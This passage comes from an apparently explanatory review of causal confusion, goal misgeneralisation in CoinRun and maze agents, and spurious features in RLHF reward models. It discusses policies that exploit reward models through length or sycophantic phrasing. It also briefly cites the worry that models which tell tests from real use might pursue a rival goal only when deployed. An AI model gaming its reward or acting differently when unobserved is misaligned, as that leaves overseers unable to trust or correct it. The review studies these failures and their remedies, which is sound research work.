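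Again, some experiments use given variables and others use images. With three given variables and three training environments, the linear algorithm dropped the irrelevant variable, and the resulting predictor had no generalisation error. A predictor that used all three variables could be wrong by any amount. In a cartpole task, also with given variables, the neural method greatly reduced the gap between training and test performance when a spurious copy of one variable changed scale.

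The image tests used a simulated running cheetah and two training environments. When the background colour changed, the neural method predicted new images better than IRM or a model trained on pooled data. Zhang and colleagues found IRM very brittle to tune. When the camera angle changed, the neural method's error in imitating an expert still grew during training, though more slowly than the baselines' errors.

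This approach would handle the brake light only if the light worked differently across the training environments. If it works the same way in every car, it doesn't help the network predict the environment, so the penalty doesn't train the encoder to discard it.

### What researchers use for robots and cars

Newer networks still suffer from causal confusion. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) repeated the Atari test with human demonstrations of 15 games. Showing the network the previous action lowered the average score of behavioural cloning in all 15, from 8,646 to 3,597 in Qbert but only from 22.4 to 22.1 in Freeway. To reduce the confusion, they recorded where the players looked and trained the network to concentrate on the same regions. This raised scores in the confounded games by 27% on average. In simulated driving from camera images, it improved on cloning by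 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. People supply the relevant regions through their gaze, so the learner doesn't have to discover them. The method also isn't designed to address the tendency to copy past actions from a sequence of observations.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, stay closest to de Haan's method. They apply masks to image features from a standard network and choose among the masks by reward. In their simulation, a two-armed robot passes a red cube from one hand to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions during training and were absent in the test.

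| Training method | Success without the extra cubes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary imitation | 23% |
| Masked network, random mask | 48% |
| Masked network, mask chosen by reward | 82% |
| Ordinary imitation, demonstrations with 1 to 6 varied extra cubes, each number equally common | 91% |

The search clearly helped, although random masking alone produced part of the gain. More varied demonstrations worked even better, but they required knowing what to vary. When most of those demonstrations contained many extra cubes, the success rate fell to between 34% and 61%.

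Chen and colleagues argue that the method does not need disentangled features. They prove that the function from the action's causes to the action is unique even if the features influence one another. But this doesn't solve the problem with F1 and F2. The function from those two features to the action is also unique, yet no mask removes the light. Their network has 153,600 image features, so the number of masks has more than 46,000 digits, and they acknowledge that searching them all is intractable. With so many masks, one may work well without identifying any causal variable.

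Better data has also helped on real robots. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied π0, a policy that takes camera images and written instructions and was pretrained on large robot datasets. They fine-tuned it on two tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint. When they swapped the viewpoints, the robot often followed the viewpoint instead of the instruction and succeeded only 20% of the time. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised success to 75%. Generating artificial images from the other viewpoint raised it to 55%.

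Their theory explains why the extra data must connect the two sets. If two equally large datasets share no tasks or viewpoints, the normalised mutual information between task and viewpoint is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total entropy, in bits, of tasks and viewpoints within the datasets. With one task and one viewpoint in each dataset, C is 0 and the normalised mutual information is 1. With four tasks and four viewpoints in each, all equally common, C is 8 and it falls to 1/3. But the viewpoint still reveals which four tasks are possible, and only overlap between the datasets can remove that link. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten in a simulation but paired each with only one task, success on new combinations fell to zero.

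Researchers can also rebalance the demonstrations they already have. In *CUPID* (2025), a real robot pulled a book from a shelf, and the background colour was correlated with the right pulling motion. The method identified the demonstrations that caused failures, and after retraining on a more balanced set, the robot succeeded 84% of the time.

None of these experiments compares its remedy with expert correction, so they don't show whether DAgger, which needed a lot of expert input in de Haan's tests, would need as much with newer robot policies. For driving, *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) calls causal confusion a persistent challenge. It lists remedies such as randomly hiding the car's past motion, training a planner with privileged information about the scene, and reinforcement learning in a simulator, but none that searches over causal graphs. *CausalDrive* (2026)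 uses a causal model that separates where the car should go from its driving style, but the designers chose those two factors themselves.

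## CoinRun: a goal that training never separates from its location

De Haan and colleagues could find the right features because, when they let the car drive, the brake light and the hazard no longer always appeared together. In the video game CoinRun, by contrast, an agent can play every training level without learning whether it is rewarded for getting the coin or for reaching the coin's location.

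*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure how well trained agents handle new levels. A program generates a practically unlimited supply of levels. In each one, the agent starts at the far left and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles in between. The agent earns a reward only by collecting the coin. An episode ends when the agent collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 time steps.

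### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes agents trained from pixels on 100,000 levels, always with the coin beside the wall at the right-hand end. In the test, the researchers put the coin at a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They did this consistently across training runs with different random starting points.

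An agent that runs to the right often hits the coin by accident, so the share of coins collected is hard to interpret without a comparison. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, tested a similar agent on 50,000 levels with random coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may simply come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. (These rates are not comparable with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.)

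In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues replicated the experiment and also made the coin invisible. The agent's average reward hardly changed, which suggests that it had been collecting coins by chance. But Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin slightly less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have, so the coin may have had some influence on its behavior.

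"Reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit the training levels, but so does "move right, whatever is there," and the agent could have learned that instead. To test this, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right.

The agent's network also has a critic, which estimates future reward and guides training but doesn't choose actions. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and across 950 images the presence of a coin made no significant difference to them. The same training had therefore taught the critic to predict high reward near the wall and the part that chooses actions to favour moving right, which are two different wrong rules.

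### Why both goals are invariant

Suppose somebody gives an invariance method the right variables as named columns. Let C be 1 if the agent touches the coin and 0 otherwise, and let E be 1 if it reaches the end and 0 otherwise. With a reward of 10 for the coin, every training episode satisfies

reward = 10·C = 10·E.

We can divide the 100,000 levels into environments by background, difficulty or number of monsters. In each environment, regressing the reward on C gives a coefficient of 10 and no error, and so does regressing it on E. Invariant causal prediction would therefore accept C alone and E alone. These two subsets have no variable in common, so the method would return nothing. This is correct given the data, but it doesn't give the agent a goal.

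The predictors 10·C and 10·E both have zero error and zero penalty in every environment, however large the penalty weight, so IRM's objective doesn't distinguish between them. The result then depends on which rule the network learns more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect proxies to be easier to learn when they rely on simpler features or give more frequent feedback, and moving right doesn't require the network to recognise a coin.

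Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might still help. This requires the coin's position to vary. Suppose that in a second environment the coin lies elsewhere in 2% of levels, and an agent that runs to the end always misses it there. Reaching the end then brings the reward in 98% of levels instead of 100%, while touching the coin still always brings it. An invariance method could use this difference to reject E. However, ordinary training also benefits from these levels and may be enough on its own.

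### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues tested this by training more agents, with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Random placement in just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. One reader estimated from an early version of the results that the 2% cut the failure rate to about a third.

Shah and colleagues varied how far the coin could move instead of how often it moved. When they placed the coin at random within the rightmost 20% of each training level, the agent learned to collect it anywhere in a level. This much variation is not always enough. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent in mazes where cheese appeared in a region around the upper right corner, and that agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

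Both teams solved the CoinRun problem by changing the program that places the coin. That program stores the coin's position as a number, but the agent receives only an image in which the coin takes up very few pixels. The 100,000 original levels varied in many ways, but not in the coin's position. A designer who had not thought of the coin's position as a variable would have had no reason to change it.

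Randomising the position also leaves other ambiguities in place. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. They then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way. If the designers had wanted it to collect lines, they would have needed to vary the colour as well.

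### A proposal to learn the variables of human preferences

Causal representation learning might find variables such as the coin's position without a person naming them. One entry in a research contest on goal misgeneralisation proposed using this method to model human preferences. A system with such a model could ask for demonstrations in situations designed to separate correlated features. The model could also represent the system's uncertainty about what people want. If the underlying mechanisms stayed the same in a new environment, the system could reuse what it had learned and adapt with little new data.

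Asking for demonstrations would be the most useful of these abilities in CoinRun. If a system represented the coin and the end of the level separately, it could ask a person to play a level with the coin in the middle. But the coin's position relative to the end never changes in training, and the theorems on identifying hidden causes require variables to change. The proposal's author accepts that a system cannot separate perfectly correlated features, but hopes a small amount of data will be enough once the correlation breaks.

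The author concedes several other limits. Causal representation learning is still immature and may require too many resources, and causal discovery is hard even when the variables are known. The later failures on the light tunnel support the concern that the field is immature. The author also doubts that AI systems should represent everything with causal models, and would use them only for human preferences. A system that has learned what people want may still not pursue it, and the proposal includes no method for making it do so. The work could also advance AI capabilities more than safety. The author therefore suggests starting with small simulated worlds, where failures would be easy to see.

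### Searching for levels with high regret

Another approach is to search automatically for levels that expose a wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies a simulated mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top left corner. The intended goal is to reach the cheese, and the rival goal is to reach the corner. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere distinguish the two goals.

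Their method uses regret, the difference between the best achievable score in a level and the agent's own expected score:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here θ is the level, π is the agent's policy and V is the expected score. Ordinary training maximises the average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax-regret training instead minimises the agent's regret on the mixture of levels that is worst for it:

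minimise over π: max_Λ G(π; Λ),

where Λ is a mixture of levels and G(π; Λ) is the average regret over it. A program called the adversary chooses the mixture.

Suppose one level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner, and reaching the cheese scores 1. One agent heads for the corner and always reaches it. Another looks for the cheese but has a 0.2% chance of failing in each level, perhaps because recognising cheese is harder than finding a corner.

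| Agent | Average score in training | Regret, cheese in the corner | Regret, cheese elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the corner | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| Looks for the cheese | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.002 |

Ordinary training favors the agent with the wrong goal, because its average score is 0.001 higher than that of the agent that looks for the cheese. In minimax-regret training, the adversary can exclude every level where the cheese is in its usual location. This raises the wrong-goal agent's regret from an average of 0.001 to 1, while the cheese-seeking agent's regret stays at 0.002, so minimax-regret training favors the cheese-seeking agent.

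The adversary looks for high regret rather than low scores because some levels allow only a low score. In a maze with no route to the cheese, every agent scores 0, so the regret is 0 and training there would teach the agent nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the worst score instead of minimising the worst regret can still produce goal misgeneralisation when even the best possible score on some levels is low.

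They also prove a result about each kind of training. Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it stops at some policy within ε of the best. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is at most ε, ordinary training could accept a policy that pursues the rival goal perfectly. With one such level in 1,000 and a tolerance of 0.01, it could accept the agent that goes to the corner, although that agent would score 0 if every level in deployment had the cheese elsewhere. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

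By contrast, a policy within ε of the minimax-regret optimum scores within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels. The proof assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could play every level perfectly and have zero regret. A policy within ε of this optimum therefore has a regret of at most ε on every mixture, including the one it meets in deployment.

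### What the adversary does in practice

In practice, no program can examine every possible mixture of levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues test two existing approximations. The simpler one, robust prioritised level replay, works as follows:

1. Generate a batch of levels, let the agent play them, and estimate its regret on each.
2. Keep the levels with the highest regret in a store of fixed size.
3. Train the agent on levels from the store, and update their regret estimates.
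4. Repeat, alternating between new levels and stored ones.

If one level in 1,000 distinguishes the goals, the generator produces about 100 such levels in every 100,000. If the store holds 100 levels and the agent has no regret on other levels, the distinguishing levels can eventually fill it, raising their share of training from 0.1% to 100%. If only one level in 100,000 distinguishes the goals, the generator must produce about ten million levels to fill the store. The second method, ACCEL, can speed this up by making small random changes to stored levels and keeping the altered levels with high regret.

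Both methods require the best achievable score in a level. A practical estimate is the highest score the agent has achieved there. But if an agent that heads for the corner has never found the cheese in a level, its highest score there is 0, so the estimated regret is also 0 and the adversary may discard a level it should keep. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore also tried calculating the best score exactly from the maze's layout, which would not be possible in most real tasks.

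The experiments varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze tasks. In the task where the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training misgeneralised until the share reached about 10%, while all the regret-based methods generalised correctly at 1%. In the task where the cheese was usually on a dish, ordinary training needed only about 1%. ACCEL with exact best scores was robust in all three tasks at every non-zero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

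The practical estimate worked less well in the third task, the one with keys and chests. The agent rarely scored highly by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates were biased, and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The regret-based methods also became less reliable in general as distinguishing levels became rarer.

### What minimax regret assumes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the agent can train on levels that expose the rival goal once the adversary has found them. Nobody has to know beforehand what that goal is or which levels expose it. In their main experiments, ACCEL could not change an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When they allowed it to, ACCEL could prevent misgeneralisation even if the generator never produced a distinguishing level. The designers still had to make the cheese movable, but they did not have to know that its position was the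 variable that mattered.

This assumption is harder to satisfy if a system can tell training from deployment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that general-purpose AI models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use. Such a system might pursue a rival goal only in real use. If it can recognise every training situation as training, the adversary cannot find one that exposes this goal, and the theorem doesn't cover deployment situations outside the set of training levels.

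The method also assumes that the reward is reliable in the levels that distinguish the cheese from the corner. Suppose a programming error rewards the mouse for reaching the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. An agent that looks for the cheese then has high regret in those levels, so the adversary selects them and training pushes the agent towards the corner. One faulty level in 1,000 would barely affect ordinary training, but the adversary could make such levels the main part of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that rewards may be wrong in rare cases like these, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain there.

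### Asking for help

If no level that separates the coin from the end of the level is available before deployment, an agent could ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues tested this in CoinRun in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024). They trained one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another with the coin placed at random. The second agent stood in for a human supervisor and supplied an action whenever the first asked for help.

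Under some of their rules, the agent requested help when its action probabilities showed uncertainty. It always did better under these rules than with no help, even when requests were rare. But it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after passing the coin, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of a level.

Trinh and colleagues then used an anomaly detector, which compares each observation with those seen in training. It worked better on the agent's internal features than on the raw images. But asking for help at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than the rules based on uncertainty. The researchers suspect that random requests help because many come early, when the supervisor can still guide the agent to the coin.

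Two further programs, trained on the test levels themselves to decide when to ask, showed how much room there was for improvement. Both did far better than random asking. The program that saw the screen requested help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The program that saw only the agent's internal features requested help 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins lay.

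Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal features do not represent the coin at all. If so, no rule based on those features could detect that the coin had moved. Their inference fits the earlier finding that making the coin invisible hardly changes the agent's reward, but the evidence is indirect. A more direct test would be to train a small network to predict the coin's position from the features.

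### Keeping two hypotheses about the goal

An agent could instead keep several possible goals open until it has evidence to choose between them. Armstrong and colleagues did this with a method called ACE. ACE trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, where it learned which situations brought a reward. It then explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without reward, and recorded the first 50 time steps of each. By comparing these recordings with the training data, it produced two hypotheses, one that the reward was for reaching the right-hand end of the level and the other that it was for reaching the coin.

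One version of the agent then maximised the average of the two hypotheses. For another version, a person looked at one typical image for each hypothesis and chose the correct hypothesis. That version trained for another 100,000 time steps using its own estimate of the chosen reward.

| Agent | Levels in which it collected a randomly placed coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
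| ACE, average of both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, hypothesis chosen by a person | 71.70% |

Armstrong and colleagues also describe a level in which the ordinary agent keeps jumping against the right-hand wall, while the ACE agent turns back for the coin. A single human choice was enough because the person recognised the coin as the goal and the correct goal was already one of the two hypotheses. The choice would not have helped if the hypotheses had been "reach the wall" and "move right".

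ACE still needed levels that distinguished the two goals, although nobody had to label them with rewards. If the coin had been at the end of all 50 new levels, ACE couldn't have separated the goals. The method is also proprietary, several of the paper's authors worked for the company that owns it, and the paper doesn't explain how ACE generates the hypotheses. The authors expect ACE to work on other examples of goal misgeneralisation, but their results cover only CoinRun.

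## Reward models for text: causal attributes named by another model

CoinRun's designers wrote a program that supplied the reward. Nobody can write such a program for "a good answer to this question", so developers of language models usually train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Like any learner, a reward model can pick up accidental patterns in its data, and the language model is then rewarded for exploiting them.

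### From comparisons to scores

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a number. A training example therefore consists of a prompt x, the answer that a rater preferred and the answer that the rater rejected. The reward model gives every answer y a score r(x, y), and the Bradley–Terry formula turns two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

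Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the probability to 73%, and a lead of two points raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)) over the examples. Only differences between scores matter, so adding five points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of the predictions.

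A reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, which turns the prompt and answer into a list of numbers. A final layer converts the list into a score. Any feature in the list, including length and formatting, can raise the score if it distinguishes preferred answers from rejected ones.

### How length can outweigh content

Suppose every comparison has a long answer and a short one, and exactly one of them is correct. The raters always choose the correct answer, regardless of length. But correct answers often need more explanation, so the longer answer is correct in 80% of comparisons. The reward model's assessment of content is right in 70% of comparisons, whether the correct answer is long or short.

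The scores that best fit these data are log odds. Looking correct adds ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points, and being long adds ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 points.

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Short, looks incorrect | 0 |
| Short, looks correct | 0.85 |
| Long, looks incorrect | 1.39 |
| Long, looks correct | 2.23 |

When content and length conflict, the reward model scores the longer answer higher, much as colour outweighed shape in Coloured MNIST. It picks the correct answer in 80% of new comparisons from the same source, but would do so in only 20% if the longer answer were correct only that often. A language model trained on these scores would increase its reward more by padding a short answer than by making it look correct.

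Judging content better would solve only part of the problem. If the reward model recognised the correct answer 95% of the time, looking correct would add 2.94 points to an answer's score and being longer would add 1.39. The answer that looked correct would win whenever the two conflicted, but padding an answer would still raise its score. Developers can remove the length bonus by balancing the data so that the longer answer is correct half the time, but only if they know that length is the problem.

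### Accurate predictions and failed robots

The first systematic evidence of this problem came from simulated robots. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained a reward model whose inputs were named state variables, such as positions, speeds and forces. A program that knew the true reward supplied 52,326 comparisons between recorded movements. The researchers then trained one set of robots on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

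| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the robots trained on it than for the more successful robots, so the problem was the reward, not the robots' training. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun because speed was slightly correlated with reward in the data.

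In nearly all the feeding robot's recorded movements, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between their positions is as good a guide as the distance. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference, so it scored moving the spoon behind the patient's head even higher than feeding the patient. Removing irrelevant columns greatly improved the reaching robot but did not help the feeding robot, because the spoon's position was relevant.

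When Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, success at feeding fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, although a robot trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without seeing the food. Noise in the comparisons made behaviour much worse while test accuracy stayed high. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network was enough, but performance rose sharply when the researchers added a column recording whether the robot had scratched the itch, a variable the network could not construct itself.

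Choosing comparisons more carefully can help. In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid worlds in which a nuisance feature accompanies success. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples while the agent moves and becomes calm when the agent stops, whether at the goal or anywhere else. The reward model learns offline, meaning from a fixed collection of recordings with no new ones added.

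IMPEC selects the recording whose rank would give it the most information about the reward, then asks a person enough questions to place that recording in a sorted list. If the answers are consistent, sorting 20 recordings takes at most 69 questions and gives the order of all 190 pairs. With the same number of questions, IMPEC raised the average return from 8.70 to 17.65 in a world with lava, but only from 1.58 to 1.67 in a task about finding doors. Each method had five runs, and the researchers say the statistical evidence is not particularly strong. Sorting also can't distinguish calm water from the goal unless some recordings show the agent stopping elsewhere.

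### Crome: asking a language model for the causes

The grid worlds had a few known features, but a text answer has too many to list. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) therefore ask a language model which attributes of an answer matter. They call their method Crome.

Crome's assumed causal graph divides the attributes of an answer into two groups. The question and the answer's causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, determine the true reward. Spurious attributes, such as length and formatting, correlate with people's choices but do not affect the true reward. There may be very many spurious attributes, and Crome does not require anyone to list them.

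Crome adds two kinds of artificial comparison to the human ones:

- **Causal pairs.** The language model rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one causal attribute, for instance by inserting a factual error. The better version counts as the preferred answer.
- **Neutral pairs.** Two existing answers appear under an unrelated question. Neither answers it, so the pair counts as a tie.

A filter keeps the pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure. Let Δ be the difference between the two scores in a pair. Crome then minimises

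Σ −log σ(Δ) + λ · Σ −½[log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)],

where the first sum covers the human comparisons and the causal pairs, the second covers the neutral pairs, and λ is 1. (The published formula has a minus sign before λ, which would reward large differences, but the accompanying text says that the term pushes Δ towards zero.) The second term is smallest when the scores are equal. In the example above, a pair that differed only in length would have Δ = 1.39 and a tie loss of 0.92, compared with 0.69 at Δ = 0.

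Srivastava and colleagues trained their reward models on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to name the attributes and rewrite the answers. They tested the models on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. The table gives accuracy for models built on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. The direct version predicts the preferred answer from the pair without necessarily scoring each answer.

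| RewardBench | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct version, average | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Direct version, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Direct version, reasoning | 85.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Bradley–Terry version, average | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Bradley–Terry version, hard chat | 58.9% | 69.2% | 65.8% |

A second benchmark, reWordBench, changes the text without changing its meaning, for example by paraphrasing it or adding irrelevant code. Crome's direct version was the most accurate on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, but it was still far from invariant. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower on reWordBench than on RewardBench. For RRM, the drop was 21.5%.

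Gemini supplied the causal variables, so Crome relies on concepts that another model already has. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B in Gemini's place, the direct version's average on RewardBench was 85.2%, and its lead over RRM shrank from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Some of the benefit therefore seems to depend on which model does the naming and rewriting, though the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

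Crome also comes with a theorem that, under idealised assumptions, the error in the learned reward grows only with the logarithm of the number of spurious attributes, which is encouraging when there are thousands of them. But the theorem takes the causal attributes as given, and assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one of them and that changing a causal attribute never alters a spurious one.

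### Rewrites that change more than intended

Language models don't produce such clean rewrites. When asked to make an answer more complete, they usually make it longer too. Suppose the better version is longer in 90% of the causal pairs. On these pairs alone, being longer would add ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 points, more than the 1.39 it added in the human comparisons. Worsening good answers doesn't balance this out, because removing detail also shortens them.

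Srivastava and colleagues use the neutral pairs to address this problem. Crome puts the long and short versions under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. This step requires no rewriting, so it introduces no new errors. However, the neutral pairs contain no relevant answers that differ only in length, so the reward model could learn to ignore length in off-topic answers and still reward it in relevant ones.

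The researchers also tried neutral pairs that stay on topic. One version rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one while keeping its own style. Another paraphrases a single answer. The rewrite may not match the content exactly, and the paraphrase may change a fact. All the versions with neutral pairs did better than causal pairs alone. Unrelated questions gave the best results on RewardBench, but rewriting the rejected answer gave the best results on reWordBench, with a gain of 12.5% over RRM, so rewrites can be useful even when they are imperfect.

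### CausalRM: splitting the representation

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents CausalRM, a method that does not use a list of attributes. It is meant to separate causal from non-causal information inside the reward model. The assumed graph has two groups of hidden factors in the prompt and answer, causal (z_c) and non-causal (z_nc). Both groups influence the score in an ordinary reward model, and CausalRM is meant to remove the influence of z_nc.

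An encoder turns the reward model's internal representation into 128 numbers for z_c and 512 for z_nc. Three further components then work on them:

- The reward head calculates the score from z_c alone.
- The decoder reconstructs the original representation from both groups, so that the encoder can't simply discard information.
- The adversary tries to predict the preferred answer from z_nc, and the encoder learns to make this difficult.

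The full objective is

L_pref + 0.001·L_KL(z_c) + 0.001·L_KL(z_nc) + 0.001·L_rec − 0.05·L_adv.

L_pref is the Bradley–Terry loss, L_rec is the reconstruction error and L_adv is the adversary's prediction error. The two L_KL terms limit how much information each group stores. The adversary minimises L_adv, while the rest of the network minimises the whole expression, which pushes L_adv up.

This objective seems unlikely to put length into z_nc. In the example with correct and longer answers, using length as well as content lowers L_pref from 0.61 to 0.45. If the encoder stored length in z_nc, the adversary could use it to lower its error from 0.69 to 0.50, and the encoder would be penalised. Both terms therefore favour storing length in z_c, where it affects the score. The limit on z_c discourages this, but storing one yes-or-no fact there adds a penalty of less than 0.01. The objective separates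 information that predicts preferences from information that doesn't, and a nuisance feature such as length does predict preferences in the training data.

CausalRM nevertheless did well in experiments where Yang and colleagues compared it with an ordinary reward model and GoalRM, an earlier method that learns representations of the goal. "Familiar" means test data from the same source as the training data, and "new" means other datasets.

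| Measure | Ordinary | GoalRM | CausalRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics comparisons, familiar | 67.9% | 68.3% | 70.1% |
| Mathematics comparisons, new | 83.0% | 82.2% | 85.6% |
| Dialogue comparisons, familiar | 70.6% | 71.1% | 72.3% |
| Dialogue comparisons, new | 59.7% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

The standard deviation of the average score across groups of mathematical answers of different lengths was 0.03 for CausalRM and 0.12 for ODIN, a method designed specifically to remove length bias. The reward models used for comparison mostly gave longer solutions lower scores, so length bias doesn't always favour long answers.

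Another experiment used the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" as a stand-in for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The phrase was added to 80% of the preferred answers in the training data and 20% of the rejected ones, so when only one answer in a pair had it, that answer was the preferred one 16 times out of 17. In the test data, the phrase was added at random to 30% of all answers. The ordinary reward model was 11.4 points less accurate on familiar data than one trained without the phrase, while CausalRM lost 1.7 points.

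This is better than one would expect from the objective. The adversary can't fully explain it, because removing the adversary lowered accuracy by only 3.3 points. Removing both limits on stored information lowered accuracy by 24.6 points, so they seem to matter more. It is unclear why these limits would exclude such a predictive phrase.

The most direct evidence comes from an intervention in which the researchers replaced the correct final answer in a mathematical solution with a wrong one and left the rest unchanged. CausalRM's score fell in 86.1% of cases, compared with 65.0% for the ordinary reward model. The researchers already knew that the final answer was a causal variable, so the test shows that CausalRM responds to this cause, but not that z_c contains only causes.

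### Optimising against the reward model

Accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is a poor guide to what happens once a language model starts searching for high scores, as the spinning robot showed. In Crome's test of this, a language model wrote N answers to each prompt, each reward model picked one, and GPT-4 compared the picks. With N = 4, Crome's pick won 28.1% of the comparisons with the ordinary reward model's pick and lost 13.9%. With N = 32, it won 44.8% and lost 21.9%. Ties were rarer with N = 32, but Crome won about 67% of the decided comparisons both times. Its advantage therefore held up as the search widened to 32 answers, though reinforcement learning can apply much more pressure than that.

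Yang and colleagues went further and used CausalRM in full reinforcement learning. They could check the final answers in mathematics and so compare the reward model's scores with real performance throughout training.

| Correct final answers | Familiar problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66.9% | 80.0% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.8% | 83.1% |
| GoalRM | 72.5% | 88.5% |
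| InfoRM | 48.0% | 49.9% |
| CausalRM | 74.0% | 89.6% |

With the other reward models, real performance declined to varying degrees during training. It declined most with InfoRM, an earlier method that limits stored information without splitting it. The language model trained with InfoRM increasingly failed to give its final answer in the required format, which partly explains the collapse. CausalRM's scores and the share of correct answers followed the same trend throughout training.

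GoalRM achieved most of CausalRM's improvement over the ordinary reward model without dividing its representation into causal and non-causal parts. Dialogue has no correct answer to check, so other language models judged the results. These judges preferred the CausalRM-trained model to each alternative, but they may share some of the biases CausalRM is supposed to remove. The mathematical training took about 26 hours on eight processors, so the experiment doesn't show how well CausalRM would work under much longer optimisation.

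### What the identifiability theorems require

Yang and colleagues prove that z_c is identifiable up to an invertible transformation, so the learned factors contain exactly the same information as the true ones. The proof requires several environments that differ only in the spurious factors, and those factors must vary enough to reveal any dependence on them. The learned factors must also have the same distribution in every environment and suffice to predict the reward.

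CausalRM's objective doesn't use environments. Its adversary receives preferences instead of environment labels, and no term requires z_c to have the same distribution across datasets. The theorem therefore gives conditions under which a split would be correct, but doesn't show that CausalRM's training produces a correct split. The researchers call recovering causal mechanisms from purely observational preference data an open challenge, and suggest that future work use several environments or explicit measurements of spurious features.

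In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) assume that developers record a proxy S for the spurious factors, such as the length of each answer. If S takes at least two values and affects the spurious factors strongly enough, a learner can recover all the latent variables that are independent of S, up to an invertible transformation. The mixing function must be invertible, but the latent variables may influence one another.

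This theorem matches its training method more closely, because the method receives S and penalises dependence on it. However, being independent of S is not the same as causing quality. If complete answers tend to be longer, completeness depends on length, and under the theorem it is one of the variables to discard. The developers also have to name the nuisance, a requirement Crome was designed to avoid.

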